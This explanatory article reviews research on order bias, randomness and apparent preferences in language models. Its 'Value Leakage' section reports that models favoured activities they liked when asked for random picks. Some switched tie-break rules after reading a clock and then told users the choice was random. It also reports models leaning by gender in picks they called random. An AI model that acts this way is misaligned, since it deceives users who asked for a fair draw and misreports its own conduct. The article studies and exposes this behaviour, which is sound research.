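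*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports even steadier results on the American law school entrance test. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8 per cent with the options in their original order and 98.7 per cent after they were shuffled. Leading models changed between 0.5 and 6.2 per cent of their answers. Small models changed 25 to 30 per cent, but with no net change in accuracy.

These exams can't show how a model chooses between equally good options, because every question has a right answer and the best models nearly always give it. Ok and colleagues point out that if a model's answer to a question changes with the order of the options, it must be wrong in at least one order. A model that averages 99 per cent over the four rotations of a four-option exam can therefore change its answer on at most 4 per cent of the questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba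 that tested four commercial models on every answer order. Tamba could detect position bias only where accuracy was roughly between 60 and 95 per cent, because above that range the models made too few mistakes.

Order clearly affected choices in Alonso's word pairs and in Huang's most evenly balanced moral dilemmas, which had no right answer. A low position bias on exams is therefore poor evidence that order won't affect a model's choice among four equally good cafés.

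### Longer lists

With two options, counterbalancing takes two calls. With more, a researcher can rotate the list or try every order. Rotation moves the last option to the top and every other option down one place, so ABCD becomes DABC, then CDAB, then BCDA. Each option appears in each position once.

| Options | Calls for every rotation | Calls for every order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
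| 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 120 |
| 10 | 10 | 3,628,800 |

Rotation takes few runs but doesn't balance which options are neighbours. In the four rotations of ABCD, A and B are next to each other three times, while A and C never are. Neighbours can affect the choice: when Jeong and colleagues put the most similar wrong answer next to the right one, Claude 3 Haiku's selection rate for that wrong answer was 43.6 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent when they kept the two apart. (The rate is presumably a share of the model's mistakes, since its accuracy was 67 per cent in both cases.) Rotation can also miss answers that would change only in an untried order, so the number of changes it finds is a minimum.

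Changing the order is still a better use of calls than repeating one order. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that compared the two at equal cost, using models to judge other models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with human judges 62.5 per cent of the time when the order varied and 60.9 per cent when one order was repeated. For ChatGPT, the figures were 58.7 and 55.6 per cent. The gains are small, but repeating one order can't remove a bias that is the same in every call.

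Position preferences also become more complicated in longer lists. In *Compensatory Biases Under Cognitive Load*, Eicher and Irgolič (2024) asked two older models to select three items from lists of 5 to 26 letters or numbers, with 1,000 trials per condition. GPT-3.5 often returned the first three items in order, which a fair draw from five items would do only 1.7 per cent of the time. When it didn't, it favoured the beginning and end of long lists over the middle. Claude Instant 1.2 rarely returned the first three in order. It tended to avoid the first item in short lists, and it favoured the third item more strongly as lists grew longer.

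The content of the list also mattered. In the longer lists, Claude Instant 1.2 almost never chose certain letters, wherever they appeared. Both models followed the instructions less well and were more biased when the prompt also required a fixed data format. Splitting the task into two calls, one to choose and one to format the answer, reduced the problem.

### Picks among equals

These biases affect random or arbitrary picks most, because the options give the model little or no reason to prefer one. In the logit example, the model picks the first of two equal options 71 per cent of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it picks the first every time, however small the advantage of being first, unless rounding reverses that advantage.

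If a program sends the same alphabetical list thousands of times, the model can keep choosing the same few names because of their position, and products in a shop's listing could benefit in the same way. Users can also bias the result without noticing. Brucks and Toubia point out that users may list their own favourite first, and a model that favours the first option will then tend to confirm their preference.

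Asking again with the list reversed is an easy check. If the model picks the same position but a different option, the position or label probably decided the choice. If it picks the same option both times, that one change of order made no difference, but the model may still favour the option for reasons unrelated to its merit, as with 7 and 42 when it is asked for a random number.

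## Do a model's likings steer picks it calls random?

Several leading models from the first half of 2026 favoured activities they had rated highly, even when users asked for a completely random pick, and they usually presented the pick as random. The evidence comes mainly from an experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). "Liking" here means only the score a model gives when asked to rate something, which may or may not reflect a real preference.

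### A tiebreak between friends

The researchers, most of them at a group called Truthful AI, listed 100 things that friends might do on a weekend in Los Angeles. The list included mundane activities, such as mini-golf and a trip to the observatory, as well as a bear hunt, a strip club crawl, a Trump rally and a pro-Palestine protest. Each model scored every activity from 0 (strong dislike) to 100 (strong liking). The researchers asked for each score 20 times, using five wordings four times each, and averaged the results.

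In fresh conversations, the same models then chose between two activities for a hypothetical group of friends who couldn't agree on plans for the next day. One wording of the prompt asked for a pick "completely at random" and told the model to ignore any preferences. The researchers ran 10,000 pairings drawn at random from the list, so each activity came up about 200 times.

For each model, they correlated the activities' scores with how often the model picked them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pick rate rose in a straight line with the score. If each pick had been a fair coin flip, the correlation would fall between about −0.20 and 0.20 in 95 per cent of such experiments.

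The researchers ran the tiebreaks with no tools, with a clock tool or with a coin tool. The clock returned the number of seconds since the start of 1970, to six decimal places. The coin returned heads or tails with equal probability.

| Model and reasoning setting | No tool | Clock | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
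| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

Without a tool, every model in the table favoured the activities it had scored highly, but with the coin, none did so by more than chance would explain. With the clock, Opus 4.8 leaned slightly towards activities it had scored low (−0.24), although a single figure that far from zero could be chance.

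A correlation doesn't measure how much a model's likings change its picks. With about 200 appearances per activity, a correlation of 0.82 could arise even if liking typically moved an activity's selection rate by only about 5 percentage points. A high correlation is also easier to get with this list, because activities as different as bear hunts and mini-golf have widely spread scores. A model's likings would probably have much less effect on a choice among four similar cafés.

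### Reading the clock first

GPT-5.5 called the clock tool in every response but still picked its favourite activities more often than the others. The clock should have worked as well as the coin, because a model can't know the last digit of the time before it calls the tool. A rule such as "even means option 1, odd means option 2" would therefore give each activity an equal chance.

The problem was that GPT-5.5 often read the time before it settled on a rule for turning it into a pick. A timestamp can be read by the last digit of the whole seconds, the last decimal place or the sum of the digits, and each option will be favoured by some of these readings. Suppose a model choosing between two options tries one fair rule and, if the result goes against its favourite, switches to a second, unrelated fair rule. The favourite loses only if both rules go against it, so it wins 75 per cent of the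 time. With three rules, it wins 87.5 per cent.

Betley and colleagues give an example from Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one conversation about where some friends should go, it read the clock, decided that an even number meant option 1, and picked Mount Baldy. In another, the same rule would have led to the nightclub, but Opus 4.7 used a different rule and picked Mount Baldy again.

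Each conversation looks fair by itself because it contains a real timestamp, a rule and a pick that follows from the rule. A reader can see that the rule changed only by comparing the two. Occasionally a model did state its rule before calling the tool, but then altered it slightly when the result favoured the other activity.

The researchers suggest that the coin leaves less room for this because it comes with a conventional rule, heads for option 1 and tails for option 2. A model could still reverse the convention after seeing the result. Fixing the rule before the draw prevents such changes with any tool.

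### More reasoning, less lean

At their maximum reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no link between how much they liked an item and whether they picked it. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the link was weaker at higher reasoning settings, with or without tools.

It isn't clear why. These models decide whether to reason at length on a given request, and Opus 4.8 did so in 66 per cent of its picks without tools at the lowest setting and 99 per cent at the highest. But it leaned about equally with and without reasoning, so the picks made without reasoning don't explain the lean. Betley and colleagues suggest that the models may be trying to pick fairly and may need a good deal of reasoning to correct a lean. Opus 4.7 without tools reasoned in only 1.7 per cent of its picks at the extra-high setting, so the comparison for that model is closer to one between no reasoning and a lot of it.

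Picks can be uneven even when the correlation is zero. With randomly drawn pairs, a model that always took option 1 would score about zero. Reasoning may therefore stop a model's likings from steering its picks but still leave some options more likely to be picked than others.

### What the models said about their picks

No single pick can show whether liking decided it, since a fair coin would also choose the favourite half the time. Betley and colleagues therefore estimated how many picks must have been biased in total. They assumed that a biased pick always goes to the activity with the higher score, and that an unbiased one goes there half the time. If b is the share of biased picks and p is the favourite's overall share, then

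p = b + (1 − b) / 2, so b = 2p − 1

For example, if favourites win 70 of 100 picks, the formula counts 40 as biased. The other 60 split evenly, which gives the favourites their remaining 30 wins.

The researchers then compared this number with what the models wrote. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified each explanation as an admission of choosing a preferred option, a warning that a language model can't be truly random, or a claim that the pick was random. Suppose that, of the 70 wins for favourites, 5 came with an admission, 15 with a warning and 50 with a claim of randomness. Even if all the admissions and warnings came with biased picks, they would account for only 20 of the 40, so at least 20 biased picks must have come with a false claim of randomness.

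On this generous count, the models' reasoning rarely disclosed that a preference had influenced the pick. It mostly described the pick as random or as a best attempt at randomness. The replies shown to users were more misleading and almost never disclosed a preference. The researchers also report many cases in which a model deliberately chose an option in its reasoning and then called the choice random in its reply.

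The count assumes that 40 of the picks were biased and 60 were fair, which is somewhat artificial. A model that gives its favourite a probability of 0.7 on every call would also pick it about 70 times in 100, but every pick would be a random draw from the same uneven probabilities. Calling those picks "random" would be true in a narrow sense, but it would still mislead the friends, who had asked for a draw that ignored preferences.

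One example, chosen because it was striking, shows how muddled the reasoning can be. Opus 4.8 had to pick between fishing off Santa Monica pier (option 1), which it had scored at 53.25, and a day trip to a bullfight in Tijuana, which it had scored at 15.5. It wrote that secretly rigging the choice would be dishonest. It then announced several imaginary coin flips and at one point named the bullfight before taking it back. It also wrote, "I keep gravitating to 1 which suggests bias". Its final answer was the fishing, which it presented as a random result.

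Most of the evidence on reasoning comes from summaries, because companies usually don't release the full text. The researchers did check the full reasoning of Opus 4.8 on this task. Warnings that the pick might not be truly random were more common there than in the summaries, but there were no admissions that the model had chosen an activity it preferred. Summarising may therefore have introduced some of the admissions found in the summaries.

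One commenter on a post about *Value Leakage* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, objected that a model might deny a bias simply because it can't detect it. Treutlein, one of the paper's authors, agreed that this was possible. He replied that the paper calls a bias "covert" if believing the model would mislead a user, whatever the model intended.

Results from another of the paper's tasks support the idea that models have trouble reporting their own biases. In that task, the user says that a donation depends on the model's estimate of the number of spots on all the world's giraffes. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reused the task and found that models acknowledged a bias in their past answers less readily than they predicted one in future answers. But poor self-knowledge can't explain the activity picks in which the model stated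 a preference in its reasoning and then claimed in its reply that the pick was random. Betley and colleagues suggest that training may have penalised models for admitting such preferences, but they didn't test this.

A model can also call its choice random when its picks are uneven in a way that has no obvious connection with liking. Zheng and colleagues showed models a picture of four buttons, A to D, with the words "Please be sure to select B", and told them to choose a button at random. With the English prompt, Kimi K2.5 avoided B, and in two replies it said it chose another button because the user wanted a random choice. But its picks among the other three were far from even, and with the Chinese prompt it chose A all 50 times.

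### Liking, or looking after the user?

The models may have steered the friends away from a nightclub or a bear hunt because of risks to their safety, money or reputation, and the models' own scores for those activities may reflect the same risks. To test this, Betley and colleagues also had the models score how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation.

The welfare scores predicted the picks nearly as well as the liking scores did, with a correlation of 0.80 versus 0.82 for GPT-5.5 without tools. The two sets of scores are hard to separate because, judging from the published figures, their correlation with each other is about 0.81 for GPT-5.5.

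The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how well one score predicts the picks after removing what the other score can explain. These are the results without tools:

| Model and reasoning setting | Liking, allowing for welfare | Welfare, allowing for liking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.39 | 0.03 |
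| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Liking scores explain the picks of Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro better than welfare scores do, while welfare scores are better for Opus 4.8. Both scores help explain GPT-5.5's picks. With the clock, GPT-5.5's partial correlation was 0.35 for liking and −0.01 for welfare, which suggests that liking guided its choice of rule. Liking also fits the picks of some individual activities better. For example, a tour of a slaughterhouse with a butchery class got few picks and a low liking score, but an average welfare score.

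Practicality may also affect the picks, and neither score measures it directly. When Opus 4.8 chose the La Brea Tar Pits over a wild pig hunt, it wrote in its reasoning that the hunt was more than three hours' drive away. In another case, it wrote that bear hunting requires a licence and has a limited season, so friends who wanted to go the next day might not be able to. A model could pick few hunts for such practical reasons even if it didn't dislike hunting.

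A desire to please the user is less likely to explain the results, because the prompts don't indicate which activity the friends would prefer, as Treutlein pointed out in the forum discussion. Even if that desire did explain the picks, they would still be unfair, because the friends had asked for a random choice and those who wanted the nightclub had a smaller chance of getting it than they thought.

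### Choosing between people

Picks that a model calls random can also favour one group of people over another. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* with questions that gave no basis for deciding. In a simplified example, a school needs a maths teacher and the model must choose between Mary and James, knowing only their names. When a prompt gave enough information to work out the answer, the models generally chose correctly.

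The main tests covered ten open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B, and the appendix covers nine more. Neither group included closed commercial models, such as Claude or Gemini. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and collected 25 answers to each version.

The researchers took the cases in which the answers to both orders included a claim to have chosen at random, and counted how often the model chose the same group both times. This rate would be 50 per cent for fair picks, zero for a model that always took option A, and 100 per cent for one that always chose the same group. Across ten models and five sets of questions about gender, it was above 55 per cent in 45 of the 50 combinations and below 45 per cent in the other five. A rate of 70 per cent, which is typical of these results, would correspond to choosing one group about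 82 per cent of the time if order had no effect.

Marcuzzi and colleagues acknowledge that searching for keywords is a crude way to find claims of randomness, so they also told the models explicitly to answer at random. The table shows the results for two sets of questions, one asking who should receive something desirable and the other asking who was more likely to have made a toxic statement. The percentages are converted from the gaps the researchers report between the two groups.

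| Model | Woman chosen for a benefit: usual prompt (%) | Told to be random (%) | Man blamed for a toxic statement: usual prompt (%) | Told to be random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 86 | 98 | 96 |
| Llama 4 | 61 | 55 | over 99 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55 | 55 | 92 | 58 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 52 | 48 | 94 | 61 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the instruction changed the models' behavior little. That is true of the two Llama models, but the instruction removed most of the lean from GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B on the toxic statements. Those near-even results don't prove that the picks were random, because a model that always chose option A would also average 50.

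Step-by-step reasoning generally made the leans stronger in this study. With the usual prompt, Llama 3.1 70B chose the woman for a benefit 89 per cent of the time when it reasoned first and 62 per cent when it answered directly. Betley and colleagues found that more reasoning weakened the lean when models picked activities. The difference may be due to the task, since reasoning can help a model make a fair pick when it is told to be random, but may produce reasons to prefer one person when it is asked who should get the job.

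Much of the lean over benefits appeared only when the models had to choose. When they could answer "Prefer not to answer", nine of the ten did so in at least 83 per cent of the benefit cases. Among the remaining picks, the split between men and women narrowed from 89:11 to 66:34 for Llama 3.1 70B, but widened from 61:39 to about 68:32 for Llama 4. On the toxic statements, most models' remaining picks were as lopsided as before, and GPT-OSS-120B's were more lopsided.

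## Does a consistent choice show that the model has a preference?

A consistent choice shows that a model consistently tends to answer that kind of question the same way. It doesn't show that the model prefers the option in any stronger sense, because a program that has no likes or dislikes can choose just as consistently.

A program that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet will pick an aubergine over a carrot, however the list is ordered or the question is worded. Its choices are repeatable and never contradict each other. An economist could give each vegetable a utility, a number that is higher for options the chooser ranks higher, and these numbers would predict every choice correctly.

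Some tests would reveal that the program is choosing alphabetically. If the questioner calls the aubergine an eggplant, the program picks the carrot. If "no preference" becomes an allowed answer, the program still picks the aubergine over the carrot, but it answers "no preference" between a potato and a turnip, because N comes before P. It also makes absurd trades, choosing five carrots over one aubergine but one aubergine over six hundred carrots. And we can't predict from its choices what it would do if someone asked it to plan a dinner.

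A language model's rule is much harder to see. Counterbalancing rules out a habit of taking the first option, and rewording rules out a reaction to one phrase. Researchers also look for contradictions among choices, allow "no preference" as an answer, ask for trades between goods, and check whether a choice carries over to other tasks. What these tests can establish depends on which of three claims is at stake:

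- **A disposition:** the model reliably chooses X over Y when someone offers both.
- **A guiding preference:** whatever makes the model choose X also shapes its other behaviour, such as the advice it gives.
- **A liking that matters to the model:** the model is in some way better off when it gets X.

The alphabetical program has only the disposition. Choice tests can establish a disposition and, if they cover enough different tasks, provide evidence of a guiding preference, but they can't establish a liking that matters to the model.

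### Cycles

Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If they choose C over A, their choices form a cycle that no set of utilities can fit.

The absence of a cycle is weak evidence when there are only three options. A chooser that flips a fair coin for each of the three pairs can produce eight equally likely results. Only two are cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the same in reverse), so the coin avoids a cycle 75 per cent of the time. Even three separate sets of three options would all come out clean 42 per cent of the time. With more options, each new option adds several comparisons that have to fit together:

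| Options | Pairs to compare | Sets of three | Chance that coin flips produce no cycle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 11.7 |
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 0.24 |

A model that always takes the first option behaves just like the coin if the researcher randomises the order of each pair. If the researcher always lists the options alphabetically, the same model never produces a cycle.

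In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two films they preferred. Each model made 20,000 comparisons from a list of 200 films. Cycles appeared in 3.8 to 12.7 per cent of the sets of three, well below the 25 per cent expected from coin flips. The rankings also held up fairly well when the question was instead which film the model liked more or which was closer to its taste. The average correlation between wordings was 0.84 to 0.88 for the four models tested this way.

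The models have a stable disposition to choose certain films, but it may reflect the films' reputations rather than the models' own taste. They chose critically acclaimed films that few people had seen over box-office hits in 66 to 88 per cent of direct comparisons. In a statistical model that included acclaim, popularity and age, the strongest predictor of a film's ranking was its user rating on IMDb. A language model trained on thousands of reviews can rank films by reputation without preferring any of them. The rankings changed a great deal when the researchers asked which film the models would recommend to a general audience, and their correlation with the "preference" rankings averaged only about 0.3.

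### The case for coherent values

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that models do have preferences. The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer. The model could answer only A or B, which is called a forced choice. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

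They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because models don't always repeat their choices, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's mean is 1 point higher than y's and both standard deviations are 1, the formula gives Φ(0.71), or 76 per cent.

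These utilities fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three formed a cycle. Larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results. The researchers could partly predict the utilities from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. When asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

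The low rate of cycles rules out coin flips and a simple position bias, but a program that chose by alphabetical order would produce no cycles at all. The model's answers to the open questions are better evidence that a preference guides its choices, because it had to produce those answers itself. Still, a model might choose the more famous of two paintings and also name a famous one when it can name any, in which case fame would explain why its answers match.

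The paper is best known for its exchange rates. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives saved in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for that country. Two quantities count as equivalent when their utilities are equal. On this measure, one Japanese life is equivalent to roughly ten American lives for GPT-4o.

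Even a slight bias can produce a ratio of ten. As an invented example, suppose that saving ten lives instead of one raises the utility by only 0.23, on a scale where the combined noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1. If one Japanese life also scores 0.23 higher than one American life, the exchange rate is ten to one, yet the model would choose the Japanese life only 59 per cent of the time in a direct comparison. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a model that responds weakly to the number of lives as well as from one that strongly favours a country.

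### Letting the model decline to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, checked the result on nationality by adding a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries, two countries at a time. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

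There are two good explanations for this. The model may have no preference among the countries, so forcing a choice exposes small, meaningless differences, much as a model asked for a random number answers 42. Or it may have a real preference that doesn't show when a neutral option is available, because its training taught it to say that all lives have equal value. Mazeika and colleagues had already suggested the second explanation, noting that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Both explanations predict the same answers, so this experiment can't decide between them. In either case, a program that accepts only A or B will get the uneven choices.

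Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 opinion questions and varied the format by reversing the answer scale or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between human answers from 15 countries. In another test, models chose between cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before they chose significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions, and so did changing their role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach.

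Many models choose a neutral answer when they are offered one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models gave one of these two answers in 48 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. A forced choice would have recorded each of those answers as a preference. But "Depends" can be the most sensible answer to an abstract question about truthfulness and privacy, so a high neutral rate doesn't show that a model would be indifferent in a particular case.

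### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do. If a model's stated preferences predict its choices in other situations, that is evidence that something is guiding both.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, asked each in ten wordings, and compared the models' answers with their choices in specific situations. (This is not the Gu who led the server experiment paper.) They found large gaps between the two. The probability of following a given principle differed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

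I don't think all of these gaps are contradictions. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the matching situation, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000, and has to choose whether he likes Veronica or Flora. The model's answer about people in general could differ from its choice for Peter without contradicting it. Another general question is about sacrificing one life to save five, but one of its specific versions sacrifices two, so someone could reasonably change their answer.

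Mahajan and colleagues' comparison is closer, because it uses the same 16 values throughout. They ranked the values by the models' stated choices, then by which values won when the models chose actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When the models had to choose in both parts, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the stated part and left them out of the ranking, that model's correlation rose to about 0.7, and most others also improved. This is some of the better evidence for guiding preferences, because the views a model states when it could have stayed neutral help to predict what it chooses in a dilemma.

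When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. Many of them answered neutrally so often that few choices were left from which to rank 16 values, so the low correlations don't mean that the models acted against their values.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried telling each model its own stated ranking before it faced the dilemmas. This lowered the correlation between the ranking and the choices for many models, including all the Claude models they tested. If the models had already been using their rankings to decide, the reminder should have made little difference or raised the correlation. So the stated ranking is probably not a rule that the models apply directly, even where it predicts their choices.

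The dilemmas are also hypothetical. A model that chooses to protect someone's privacy in a story may not do the same with a real user's files. The leisure-activity experiment is closer to a real task, because the models' liking scores predicted their picks when users asked them to choose at random.

### Trades in dollars

A model can rank options consistently but be inconsistent about how much more it values one than another. Suppose it values B at $10 more than A, C at $10 more than B, and C at $100 more than A. These answers all fit the ranking C, B, A, but no set of dollar values fits them, because the first two imply that C is worth only $20 more than A.

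Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, looked for this problem with flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They gave six models a description of a customer's tastes and asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. They also showed the models two priced items and asked how much one price would have to change to make the customer indifferent. If the customer would pay $400 for one flight and $350 for another, and the tickets cost the same, the second ticket should need a $50 discount to make the customer indifferent.

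The researchers asked each question 15 times, averaged the answers, and found the dollar values that best fit those averages. The first three columns of figures show the typical remaining error as a percentage of the average price. The last column shows how often the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Flights (%) | Apartments (%) | Hotels (%) | Opposite offers favoured |
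|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 19.9 | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1 | 2.0 | 18.9 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 19.2 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0 | 3.2 | 23.2 | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9 | 6.1 | 36.0 | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0 | 2.8 | 44.9 | 1 of 48 |

Every model failed the test of whether its choices fit a single set of values. The errors were small for flights and apartments and much larger for hotels, but the hotel questions had a different structure, so the comparison is rough.

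The models judged what a customer would pay, so these results don't directly measure their own preferences. They do show that a model can give stable averages and mostly consistent rankings even though its amounts don't add up, which is a reason to be careful with exchange rates, since those depend on amounts. But failing the test doesn't show that a chooser has no preferences, because people's answers about what they would pay also change with the form of the question. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so we can't tell whether people would have done better.

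### The same choice in a news article or a Reddit post

A model usually has to choose between outcomes as part of some other task, rather than being asked directly which it prefers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task affects the choice. They gave five models every pair from a set of 50 outcomes, modelled on those in *Utility Engineering*, in five settings: as a bare question, and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The model reasoned briefly within the task and then chose A or B.

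The order of the outcomes stayed broadly the same across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between a model's rankings in two settings. The correlation is this high partly because the list included outcomes such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which would be far apart in any sensible ranking. On average across the models, 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The order was least stable for outcomes involving animals, human lives and the AI's own survival.

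Some of these changes affect what people might conclude about safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

Exchange rates varied more than rankings did. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that spread is chance, because noise in the estimates widens the range. Between two settings, the rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

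In a related experiment, Llama 3.3 70B compared 15 countries on questions such as which had "better vibes" or was more democratic. Changing the setting significantly altered its choices in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing and 5 per cent for changing the temperature, which is about what chance alone would produce.

Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted. A ghostwriter might argue for different things in a newspaper column and a Reddit post without changing their own views. Asking the bare question doesn't avoid this problem, because it also suggests a certain kind of answer. In these experiments, the bare question was often one of the more unusual settings, and it produced formal, essay-like reasoning.

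### One ranking or several?

Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's inconsistent choices as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that many models behave as if they switched between several rankings.

Adding up a model's choices over many runs can produce a cycle even if the ranking behind each choice is consistent. Suppose a model uses the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. A comes ahead of B in two of the three orders, B ahead of C in two, and C ahead of A in two, so the totals form a cycle.

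Seven open-weight models compared every pair of items within four sets of 50, in four wordings and both orders. They chose which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A statistical model with up to five rankings usually predicted unseen choices at least as well as a model with one ranking, and much better on some tasks.

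Their test against a single ranking is limited because it assumes that the noise is the same for every option, while the formula in *Utility Engineering* lets the noise differ. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, but only Z's utility varies much, with a standard deviation of 4. X will then almost always beat Y but will beat Z only 69 per cent of the time, even though Z ranks lowest. In the researchers' test, that pattern would count against a single ranking. But uneven noise can't explain a true cycle, such as the one with the athlete, because with a single ranking the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

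Several rankings don't have to mean several sets of values either, because they also appeared in questions of fact. Two of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in size among the 50 cities, but its main ranking put Denver 41st. The model was confused about Denver's size, and similar confusion could explain some of its moral choices. The number of rankings also varied with the subject. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, but it took about three to describe its choices between jokes.

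Each call returns one answer, so if a model switches between rankings, its average preference may be a poor guide to what any one user will get.

### Does the choice matter to the model?

The questions about cities also show that coherent answers don't establish that a model likes what it picks. Gemma 4 31B's answers about population fitted a single ranking, so they passed the same test as its answers about whom the car should hit. The model gave the population answers by using an order it had learned, which doesn't mean that it likes New York.

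The model could answer "Which do you prefer?" in the same way, by giving the option that people usually rate more highly or the one a helpful assistant ought to choose. Finding the ranking in the model's internal activations wouldn't show that it is a preference, because the model presumably represents the sizes of cities internally too. Testing more choices, or more varied ones, would show more precisely what the model does, but not whether it is better off when it gets what it chose.

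When a dog always goes to the same bowl, we infer that it likes the food there, but only because we have other reasons to think that dogs enjoy food. People disagree about whether we have any such reasons for language models. Some researchers who run these tests avoid the inference. Chawla and colleagues use "preference" to mean only that a model behaves "as if" it had a ranking, and Jee and Shaw make no claim about what goes on inside the models.

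Developers have also used choice tests to study model welfare, the question of whether things can go well or badly for a model. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports that the model's choices between pairs of options changed substantially depending on who asked and how. The test covered only a narrow welfare scenario, but if the choices depend that much on the questioner, they are doubtful evidence even of a stable disposition.

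## How can an even or repeatable choice be obtained?

The simplest way to get an even choice is to make the draw outside the model. A person or a program numbers the options, writes down a rule for turning a number into an option, draws a number, and keeps a record of the numbered list, the rule and the number drawn. For four cafés, the program might draw a whole number from 1 to 4 and take the café with that number. Each café then has one chance in four, whatever the model's logits are. The model can still find the cafés or describe the chosen one.

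People have to set the rule for turning a number into a choice before they draw the number, because the same number can often be read in more than one way. If the program draws a 2 and nobody has said whether the list starts at 0 or 1, whoever reads the number can pick the second café or the third, whichever they prefer. GPT-5.5 seems to have done much the same when it read a clock before settling on a rule. Redraws can also favour one option. If someone allows one redraw whenever their favourite of four cafés doesn't win, its chance rises from 25 per cent to 1 − 0.75², or 44 per cent. A record of the list, the rule and every draw lets other people check for both problems.

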